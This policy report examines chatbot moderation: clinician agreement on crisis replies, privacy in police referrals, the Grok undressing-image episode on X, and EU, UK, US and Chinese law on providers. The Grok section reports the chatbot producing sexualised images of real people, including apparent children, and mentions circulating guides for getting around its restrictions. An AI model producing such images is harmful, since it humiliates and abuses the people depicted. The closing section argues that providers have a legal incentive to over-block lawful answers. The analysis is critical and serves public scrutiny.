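Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Some may have thought an answer too cold while others thought it too permissive. A score of 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's chosen standard. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether an answer meets that standard.

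None of these figures measures what happens to the user afterwards. Someone may receive an ideal reply and never call the crisis line. To find out whether the replies help, researchers would need to follow consenting users over time and compare different responses.

### Privacy and wider monitoring

The main objection to more intervention is that it requires more surveillance, because providers can find a rare dangerous user only by scanning the conversations of many harmless ones. After OpenAI described its police referrals in August 2025, Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that users reacted angrily. A German report on the policy, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, asked whether OpenAI scanned every conversation, including those of paying users who had opted out of training, and which country's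 police it would contact.

Chatbots make the problem worse because people tell them things directly. Belli (2026) notes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies usually have to infer a person's vulnerabilities from behaviour, while a chatbot's user may state them. If people expect a visit from the police, those who most need help may stop asking for it. A provider would then detect fewer crises despite monitoring more extensively.

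OpenAI replies that automated systems do most of the scanning and people see only flagged material. Its reviewers have limited access, work on secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It reserves deeper investigation for a small number of serious cases. These limits reduce the intrusion, but outsiders cannot check how well they work. Belli points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so an outside audit may depend on users donating their records.

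Human review also reduces false alarms, although it cannot remove them. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags just 0.01% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Reviewers then decide whom to report:

| Reviewers' standard | Planners reported | Planners missed in total | Innocent people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 80% of flagged planners and 1% of the others | 72 | 28 | 100 |
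| Looser: refers 90% of flagged planners and 5% of the others | 81 | 19 | 500 |

The looser standard reports nine more people who are planning an attack and 400 more who are not. Many people would accept that if each report led to a careful conversation, but fewer would if it led to an armed raid. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which the provider does not control. The direct contacts with Canadian police that O'Leary promised should make referrals faster, but officers will still have to judge what a chat log means.

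Supporters of wider reporting often compare chatbots with therapists, who keep patients' secrets but may have to disclose them when someone's life is at risk. The comparison supports an exception to confidentiality, but it helps little in setting the threshold for reporting. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions in person before calling anyone, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only text from someone whose name, age and seriousness are uncertain.

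OpenAI relies on only part of the comparison. It cites the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT conversations as a reason not to report self-harm, but tells the court that it does not have a therapist's duty to warn. Both positions can be correct, but together they leave users without the professional standards that normally accompany such confidences, and possible victims without the protection that a therapist might owe them.

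Consent can avoid part of the conflict. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Scans ChatGPT Conversations and Reports Threats to Law Enforcement* lists a later report of its launch. A user who chooses a sister or a friend has agreed to the intrusion in advance and knows who will be notified. The feature is less likely to help when a user plans to attack other people, because that user has little reason to choose a contact.

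## Sexualised images from Grok and the rules of social platforms

Moderation failures can also harm people who never used the system. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs posted on X. The same group owned X and xAI, so it controlled both the model that made the images and the network where they spread.

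### From an editing feature to a block

X has offered Grok to its users since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). When someone mentions @Grok in a post, the chatbot can reply with a public post. xAI runs a separate Grok website and app. In August 2025, the company introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the website that allowed adult content, including full nudity.

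AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that requests such as "@Grok, put her in a bikini" increased throughout December 2025. X released a feature for altering images and videos late that month. Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) reports that the requests surged soon afterwards. A stranger could reply to a woman's holiday photograph with a one-sentence request, and the altered picture would appear beneath her post.

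On 28 December, Grok posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged about 12 to 16 and attributed them to a failure in safeguards. But a chatbot's post is not a company statement or reliable evidence of what went wrong. Musk responded on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Payment details may make offenders easier to trace, but the limit did not change what subscribers could request. AI Forensics complained that X had turned the restriction into a source of income.

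On 14 January (already 15 January in Europe), X announced a block to stop Grok from altering pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the change reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant, another way to use the chatbot within X. The block also depended on the user's location. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

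In June 2026, *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. The investigation does not show how many of the images users had made since January.

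Reuters tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated this finding in October but did not date the tests, so it does not show how Grok behaved that month.

### What the written rules covered

X and xAI had relevant rules before the editing feature appeared. X said that its rules applied to AI-generated content and that it enforced them regardless of how a user had made the content. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of a voluntary European code of practice, which committed it to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

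| Date | Stated rule or limit | What Grok did | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | X's rules cover AI-generated content, and xAI bans pornographic images of real people | Undressed people on request, including some who looked like children | Bans not applied, and swimwear left vague |
| 3 January 2026 | Users who make illegal content face the same consequences as uploaders | Continued to make sexualised edits | No limit on the model's output |
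| 9 January | Only subscribers may generate or edit images on X | Continued for subscribers | No new limit on content |
| 14 January | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Reportedly still made swimwear images in three countries the next morning | New rule not applied everywhere |
| June 2026 | The January restrictions and earlier bans | Grok.com still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes | Bans not applied to hosted images |

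For sexualised images of children, the problem was clearly enforcement. These rules plainly did not allow such images, and AI Forensics found that users could get sexualised edits with simple, direct requests.

Enforcement also had few staff. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report based on internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Automated filters can do most of the checking at that scale, but people have to design and test them before a company releases a new editing tool.

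Pictures of adults in swimwear are a harder case. A bikini photograph is not pornographic in the ordinary sense, so a moderator could conclude that xAI's ban did not cover it, but the woman pictured could reasonably object that a stranger had undressed her in public. AI Forensics argues that laws limited to "sexually explicit" images miss this kind of harm, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

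The January block dealt with part of this gap. It replaced a judgement about how pornographic an image was with two simpler tests of whether the person was real and whether the clothing was revealing. The first is fairly easy to apply to an edit, because the user supplies or points to a photograph. The second is still vague, and neither would stop someone from editing a hijab out of a photograph. The block also stops people from editing pictures of themselves, for example to see how a swimsuit might look.

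A rule based on consent would match the harm more closely, but a model usually cannot verify consent. It can at least refuse when the user admits that the person pictured has not consented, though the Reuters tests suggest that Grok did not reliably do so.

### Counting the images

Grok made 4.6 million images on X in 11 days from late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, analysed a sample of 20,000 of them and estimated that 3 million of the total were sexualised, including 23,000 that showed children.

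The estimate of three million sexualised images is statistically much more reliable than the estimate of 23,000 images of children. Three million is about 65% of the total, and a random sample of 20,000 would estimate that share to within 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images. The images of children are only 0.5% of the total, so that estimate depends on about 100 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. Mistakes in judging what is sexualised, or how old someone looks, would add to the uncertainty in both estimates.

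Vergnolle describes the result as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, not its minimum, and a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even so, the low end of the range is nearly 1,700 images a day.

The Center did not separate edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people, so the figure of 3 million is not a count of victims. The distinction matters a great deal for adults, because nobody's consent is needed for a picture of an invented woman in a bikini. It matters less for children, at least in the UK, where possessing sexual images of under-18s is illegal even if they are artificial.

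AI Forensics measured something different. Between 25 December and 1 January it collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images that Grok had posted, without selecting for any kind of content. It found that:

- 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people were women.
- 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, including some under five. They were not necessarily in minimal attire.
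- 6% showed public figures. There were more than 350 of them, and a third were politicians.
- 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to someone else's post, and 83% of the people asking appeared to be men.

The 53% figure and the Center's 65% figure are based on different dates and definitions, so the gap does not show that the problem grew. "Minimal attire" could include an ordinary beach scene or a user's picture of himself. The share of replies is better evidence that many requests concerned other people's photographs, although a reply can also ask for something unrelated.

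By 13–14 January, the share in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. Most of the drop came before or around the time X announced its block, so X had probably already changed something. The limit to subscribers may also have contributed, if subscribers' requests differed from other users'.

A percentage alone does not show how many images remained. At the earlier average of about 420,000 images a day, 10% would still be 42,000, though the actual number was probably lower because fewer people could use the tool.

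### Why Grok's own site and app behaved differently

While the figures for X improved, *Wired* and AI Forensics found much more explicit material on Grok's website and app, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it selected them, so this result cannot be compared with the 53% on X or used to estimate what most people do on the site.

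xAI designed the site to allow more, which is one reason for the difference. Spicy Mode permitted nudity, so a filter had to distinguish invented adults from real people and from anyone who might be a child, rather than block every naked figure.

Another reason is that X had applied its new safeguards to only one product. A company can use different filters for the same model in different products, so blocking edits in public replies on X does not automatically change what the model produces elsewhere. The reported exception for the Grok Assistant suggests that the safeguards did not cover all of X either.

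Visibility probably also played a part. Anyone, including the women in the photographs, could see and count the public replies on X. On the website, users choose whether to share what they make, so a victim may never learn that an image exists.

Regulators also had less power over the site. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The relevant UK duties cover content that users share with one another or find through a search, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could still consider whether the service needed age checks for pornography.

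AI Forensics wrote in January that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, did not cover Grok's website and app. It called the result regulatory arbitrage, meaning that a harmful capability remained available where the rules were weaker. The outcome fits that description but does not prove intent, because a company that fixed its most public product first and neglected the others would have produced much the same pattern.

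The meaning of Musk's warning about "illegal content" also depended on whether a user made the request on X or on the website. In the UK, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in January, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February. A request on X could lead straight to illegal sharing because Grok posted the result. The same request on the website might not have broken these laws before 6 February, provided the image showed an adult and the user kept it private.

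### The investigations in December 2026

No regulator's decision on Grok had settled the matter by early December 2026. Ofcom's case, opened on 12 January, was the most fully documented. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records that Ofcom announced it would test X and Grok on X in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. A regulator can use such tests to check what the system does, because a company's written answers mainly describe what it intends.

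Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some pornography on X remained accessible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. After X changed its systems, Ofcom set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content and made no findings on them. Ofcom noted that the access problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

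The remaining investigation concerns illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out its case and give X a chance to reply. It planned another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom also announced in October that X had met targets for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content more quickly. Those targets came from separate commitments that X made in May, so meeting them does not show that X had fixed the problems with Grok.

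The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report first. The Commission said these risks "seem to have materialised".

The European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no preliminary findings on Grok by 6 November, and on 3 December Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided. This was not unusually slow, since the Commission took about nine months to reach preliminary findings against the shopping site Temu and ten months in a case against Pornhub.

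Two other entries for X on the list are easy to mistake for results in the Grok case. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the editing feature existed. In July 2026, it accepted an action plan from X. The plan probably followed from that fine, since Temu's action plan also came after a fine.

Part of the European case depends on what counts as X's service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although AI Forensics notes that they identified generative AI in general as a source of risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. One of X's reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

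Other authorities are looking at Grok's developer, xAI, as well as the platform, X. In February, the UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation into how the two companies developed and deployed Grok and whether they used personal data lawfully. French authorities and California's attorney general had begun inquiries in January.

In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that it misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, alleging that abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. If the states are right, clearer rules would not have prevented the harm, because the company had chosen not to enforce its existing rules. The courts have not yet ruled. X responded to the states with a long statement about protecting children, and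 SpaceX put the legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing, according to Clubic.

The EU has meanwhile adopted a more specific prohibition, the AI Act's ban on nudification apps. It applies from 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

### How other platforms treat AI-generated content

Most social platforms' rules assume that a user makes an image somewhere and then posts it. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao and colleagues examined these rules on 40 popular platforms, including X. They used a program to collect 2,518 web pages between April and June 2025, and kept the 361 that dealt with AI-generated content, which came from 29 platforms. Two researchers then checked and classified the relevant passages.

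They found six approaches, which can overlap:

| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI-generated posts | 25 |
| Require, encourage or add labels | 18 |
| Offer users information or controls | 17 |
| Control the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limit earnings from AI-generated content | 6 |
| Restrict AI-generated posts that break no other rule | 5 |

An advantage of the most common approach is that platforms that already ban non-consensual intimate images don't need a new ban for each tool that can make them. A victim also suffers much the same harm whether someone used Grok or ordinary editing software.

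However, an old rule may apply the wrong test to a new kind of image. Pornhub's policy prohibits "any 'deepfakes' whatsoever", but defines them as manipulations meant to deceive viewers. Grok, a well-known chatbot, posted its edits on X as replies, often below the original photograph, so few viewers would have thought they were real. A strict reading of Pornhub's definition could therefore exclude such images, even though they can humiliate the people shown.

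Only nine of the platforms defined AI-generated content, and their definitions varied too. TikTok included anything that AI had generated or modified. Pixiv, an art site, included only work made entirely or mostly by AI. A real photograph in which AI has changed only the clothes would count on TikTok but arguably not on Pixiv.

Labels do little for the person depicted. YouTube and Vimeo recognised this and stated that a label does not excuse content that breaks their other rules. Reddit acted at an earlier stage by banning links to apps that make non-consensual nude images.

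The policies barely covered appeals. Only Reddit and X described them when discussing how they moderate AI-generated content, and neither explained how an appeal about such content would work. Pinterest and Vimeo offered a narrower option, letting users challenge a label that wrongly identified their work as AI-generated.

The researchers collected these policies about six months before X released the editing feature, and platforms may have changed them since. They studied written policies, which can differ from what platforms do, as they did at X.

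### When one company makes and hosts the image

Gao and colleagues observe that treating AI-generated content as ordinary user content makes the people who create and share it responsible, rather than the AI system. Musk's warning also held users responsible, as do xAI's terms, under which users "own and are responsible for" the output. This works reasonably well when someone makes an image with one company's tool, looks at it, and uploads it to another company's site.

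When a user on X typed a request, the @Grok account posted the image publicly before the user had seen it. This does not excuse someone who asked Grok to undress a stranger, because they wanted that result. But if an innocent request produces a revealing image, the user did not choose it or knowingly publish it.

The usual penalties are also poorly suited to Grok's replies. A platform normally removes a forbidden post and, after repeated violations, restricts the account that posted it. Deleting Grok's reply does not penalise the person who requested it, and suspending @Grok would stop everyone from using the account. X therefore needs a rule for when the requester is at fault for Grok's reply.

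Detection methods designed for uploads have a similar gap. X uses hashes, which are digital fingerprints, to recognise known abuse images and intimate images that victims have reported. A newly generated picture has no matching hash in the database, so a filter has to assess the request or the picture itself.

European law partly protects platforms from liability for what users post, on the assumption that harmful content comes from users. AI Forensics argues that this assumption does not hold when the company's own model generates the image. It adds that victims have no clear way to seek a remedy from the model's maker, because the EU's rules for AI models do not create civil liability for harmful output and its revised product liability law has not yet been tested.

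One argument for leaving most of the responsibility with users is that people can misuse any image editor, and no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce a harmful picture. A company liable for every failure might block all edits to images of people, including harmless ones. AI Forensics accepts that perfect prevention is impossible and proposes judging companies by whether they adopted safeguards, such as filters, and how well these worked.

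By that standard, X and xAI are in a weaker position than the maker of an ordinary image editor. The misuse was easy to foresee, the requests were simple, and the same corporate group provided both the model and the audience. When a platform uses another company's model, each company can argue that it may lack information the other has. X and xAI have less of that excuse because their common ownership meant they could combine reports from victims with controls on the model.

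The connection between X and Grok matters more to the person in the photograph than which company is formally responsible. Reporting a post on X may get one image removed, but anyone can ask Grok for another. When X upholds a report, it could also block further edits of the same photograph, both on X and on Grok's website. It would also need to let the person appeal a rejected report, even if she had no account with either service.

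Other platforms face parts of the same problem. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 17 offered their own AI tools, and 14 of those described controls on what the tools produced or how users could share it. A platform that offers both a generator and a place to post needs to decide what happens when the two sets of rules conflict, such as whether an image stays online if xAI's policy forbids making it but X's moderators find that it breaks none of X's rules.

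## What the law requires of providers

Legislators wrote most laws on online content for sites that carry other people's words and pictures. A chatbot's provider runs the system that writes the answers, so it is often unclear whether those laws apply. The table compares four legal systems as of December 2026. It shows what content each one requires providers to stop, and whether providers have to publish their rules, give reasons and offer an appeal.

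| | Content to stop | Published rules | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Illegal content that someone has reported; very large services must also reduce wider risks | Yes, for all intermediary services | Yes, for hosting services | Yes, for online platforms |
| UK | Illegal content and content harmful to children, on services under the Online Safety Act | Yes, for those services | No general duty | A complaints procedure at those services |
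| US | Under federal law, mainly child sexual abuse material and reported intimate images | No general duty, though California requires companion chatbots to publish a self-harm protocol | No general duty | No general duty |
| China | A broad list that includes threats to national security, obscenity and false information | Partly: providers must sign service agreements and explain suitable uses | None in the 2023 Measures | A complaints channel, and complaints to the authorities |

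The duties in the EU and UK rows help a chatbot's user only if the chatbot counts as one of the services named there.

### When the host is also the writer

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people supply. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Bassini and Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that the providers of these services are treated differently from publishers because they have no editorial control over what users post. They therefore have no general duty to monitor posts, and are usually liable for an illegal one only if they fail to act on a report. Chatbots may not fit this category, because their users supply only the prompts and the model generates the replies.

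Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local builder. The chatbot might quote a newspaper report of the builder's trial for fraud and link to it. This resembles a search result, and the newspaper is responsible for what it wrote. The chatbot might instead summarise the report and turn an acquittal into a conviction, adding its own error to facts the newspaper supplied. Or it might invent a conviction without any source. In that case the claim came only from the provider's system, so the builder has no other author to sue.

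Removing the false statement, the usual remedy on social networks, also works poorly for chatbots, because a chatbot can produce the same accusation in new words whenever someone asks.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way and that OpenAI had four months to comply. The Commission can designate services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

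The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that a written answer based on live web pages fits this definition as well as a list of links does. The preamble to the EU's AI Act supports this reading, since it describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single output.

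Their argument is weaker for answers that ChatGPT writes from its training data alone. They consider these answers the next step in search because users want the same thing from them as from search. But the definition describes searching websites, and a model that answers from its training does not search any. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web in response to 46% of queries. The model determines when to search, which could affect whether an answer clearly falls under the law.

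The designation does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The data could help outsiders investigate changes in refusals that they can currently only observe.

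These duties concern risks to society as a whole. A user who wants to dispute a particular decision depends on other parts of the *Digital Services Act*, which apply to different kinds of service:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it means for a ChatGPT user |
|---|---|---|
| Clear published terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Applies at least to the search function |
| Reasons for a restriction (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store users' information | Depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a host |
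| Internal complaints and outside dispute settlement (Articles 20 and 21) | Online platforms, except small ones | Probably limited to features that publish users' material |

Article 14 requires terms to be written in "unambiguous" language. You.com's ban on "gratuitous violence" would probably not meet that standard, because careful readers can interpret it in two ways. The article covers restrictions on information that users provide, so it clearly applies to a rule about prompts but less clearly to one about what the model may write.

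The duty to give reasons has the same limit. If OpenAI is a host and closes an account because of the user's prompts, Article 17 requires it to identify the term it relied on and explain how the prompts broke that term. A notice that mentions only activity "not permitted under our policies" would not be enough. A refusal is harder to classify, because the novelist's request remains in the chat and the provider has declined to write something.

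It is unclear whether ChatGPT is a host under the DSA. The law does not assign search engines to any of its categories. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store people's queries to personalise results, and that ChatGPT also stores prompts and conversations. One objection is that people who type a query want an answer, not storage, but this is less convincing for ChatGPT, which saves chats.

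The right to complain applies only to online platforms, which are services that also make users' information available to the public. Private chats do not meet this test. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can publish, come closer. If OpenAI removes a published custom GPT, its creator may therefore have a better legal claim than a novelist whose request for a stabbing scene is refused.

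### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act now bans nudification apps.

Verfassungsblog's article uses self-harm to show that rules for models don't cover every safeguard a chatbot needs. A developer can test how a model responds to someone who mentions suicide and train it to respond better, but warning the user, interrupting the chat and contacting emergency services are functions of the finished product. Two companies could therefore build chatbots on the same well-tested model and offer very different protection.

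The AI Act does not give users a general right to an explanation or an appeal when a chatbot refuses a request or a provider closes their account. Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* warns that generative AI may create gaps in the enforcement of both laws.

### Which chatbots the UK law covers

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. In *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. Services covered by the Act must have clear terms explaining how they protect users from illegal content, and must apply those terms consistently. Users can complain if a service removes their content or bans them because it believes the content is illegal.

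Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

A companion chatbot that encourages suicide could meet all three. If its developer added web search, the Act would apply, even though the dangerous conversation might be identical. In DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), published on 8 December, the UK government accepts that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections.

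Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close the gap by extending the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can generate AI content. The government's consultation covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act for a user, and closes on 26 January 2027. Regulations are due later that year. Companies that then fail to reduce the risk of illegal content could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

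The power covers illegal content and the use of AI to commit or assist certain serious crimes. Ministers could not use it to stop a chatbot from praising an eating disorder to a teenager if the answer broke no law. Social networks have duties to protect children from such material, so the power would remove only part of the difference between them and standalone chatbots.

Under the same 2026 Act, companies must also remove intimate images shared without consent, within 48 hours of a report, and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). A UK government memorandum describes this as a duty for user-to-user and search services, so it does little about an image that a standalone generator shows to one person. New criminal offences cover nudification tools and, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime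 and Policing Act 2026* (2026), AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

### Section 230 and generated text

American law imposes few moderation duties, so the main dispute is over who is liable for harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Meta.

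Whether the law protects a chatbot's maker depends heavily on the word "another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Reason, an American magazine, sets out the argument that a chatbot is the speaker of its own answers, which would leave its maker without protection. In 2023, the law's two authors opposed extending the protection to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Their view carries some weight but does not bind a court.

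The argument for protecting providers is that a model is a tool that responds to the user's prompt and draws on text written by others. This is persuasive if the user pastes in a defamatory letter and asks for a translation, but much weaker if the user asks a neutral question about the builder and the model generates a false claim that the builder committed a crime.

Courts have so far decided cases that only partly resemble these. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes three from the same federal court in northern California, none of which concerned a chatbot's answer to a user's question. In *Ryan v. X*, the court held that a site does not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, it found that the law might not protect a company whose AI tools enhance or rewrite content, particularly advertisements.

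*Bouck* also has limited force. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true at that stage, and that the decision does not bind other courts. Even so, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) suggests that judges are becoming more reluctant to dismiss such cases early. Plaintiffs whose cases survive can gain access to a company's internal documents.

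Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had not used Section 230 as a defence in a lawsuit over harm to a user. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, so those cases are unlikely to produce a ruling.

Even without Section 230's protection, plaintiffs would have to show that a provider owed them a duty and that its conduct caused the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The constitutional protection of free speech is another possible defence, but a victim's widow disputes it in a case about the same attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI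 In Shooting Suit*. The Raine family's suit may lead to an earlier ruling on some of these questions.

Users whom a provider wrongly blocks have even less legal protection. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and Section 230 protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable.

### American laws on intimate images and companion chatbots

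The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty applies mainly to sites and apps whose primary purpose is to host users' content, so it covers X but probably not a standalone image generator. The Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made would fall outside it.

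The Act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, but gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore has a strong reason to delete the image anyway, especially since it has only 48 hours to check.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, without having to settle who wrote the chatbot's answer.

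The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An app that sells virtual girlfriends clearly qualifies. ChatGPT is a harder case, because its maker sells it as a general assistant but some people use it as a friend. Providers have to decide whether their chatbot meets the definition before a court rules on the question.

A stricter bill in Congress, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Senator Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. In late June it was still awaiting a vote in the full Senate.

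The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that civil liberties groups consider the bill's language overly broad. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes the restricted products as chatbots that show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. A good tutor does many of these things, so a cautious provider might exclude teenagers from educational chatbots too.

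### China's rules for providers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since 15 August 2023, treat providers as producers of online content, which avoids the question of who wrote the answer. A provider that discovers illegal output must act promptly, for example by stopping generation or retraining the model. If users break the law with its service, the provider may have to warn them and report them to the authorities.

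The Measures also require providers to write clear, specific and practical labelling rules, train annotators and check samples of their work. These requirements address some causes of inconsistent labels. But the labelling rules must follow a law that requires content to reflect "core socialist values" and not undermine social stability. To give annotators precise instructions, a company has to decide for itself what those phrases cover, and the authorities may later disagree.

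Users can complain to the authorities or to the provider, which has to respond promptly. This helps someone who finds false information about themselves in an answer. But a user who complains about being refused an answer on the Tiananmen massacre has little chance of success, because such refusals are probably what the rules are meant to produce.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users in China. Providers would have to watch for signs of harmful use and, in some cases where a user seemed at risk of self-harm, hand the conversation to a human operator. This goes further than SB 243, which requires a published procedure but not a human takeover. The rules would also mean extensive monitoring of people's most personal conversations, under a law that restricts political speech.

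### Over-blocking and harm without a remedy

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, of The Future of Free Speech, worry that vague laws encourage companies to block lawful speech. In their country assessment, they criticise the EU's broad hate speech rules and its poorly defined "systemic risk" provisions. Under the DSA, for instance, OpenAI must assess risks including negative effects on public debate and elections. A misleading but legal campaign speech might have such an effect, and the law doesn't specify how many such speeches ChatGPT may write.

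Providers might be too cautious if an unlawful answer costs them far more than a lawful one earns. Suppose a lawful answer earns a provider one penny, while an unlawful one costs it an average of £100 in fines and legal fees. The provider is then better off financially if it blocks any answer with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being unlawful. At that threshold, it blocks about 9,999 lawful answers for each unlawful one. The real figures are unknown, and annoyed customers may leave, but vague wording in the law increases the number of answers that carry some legal risk.

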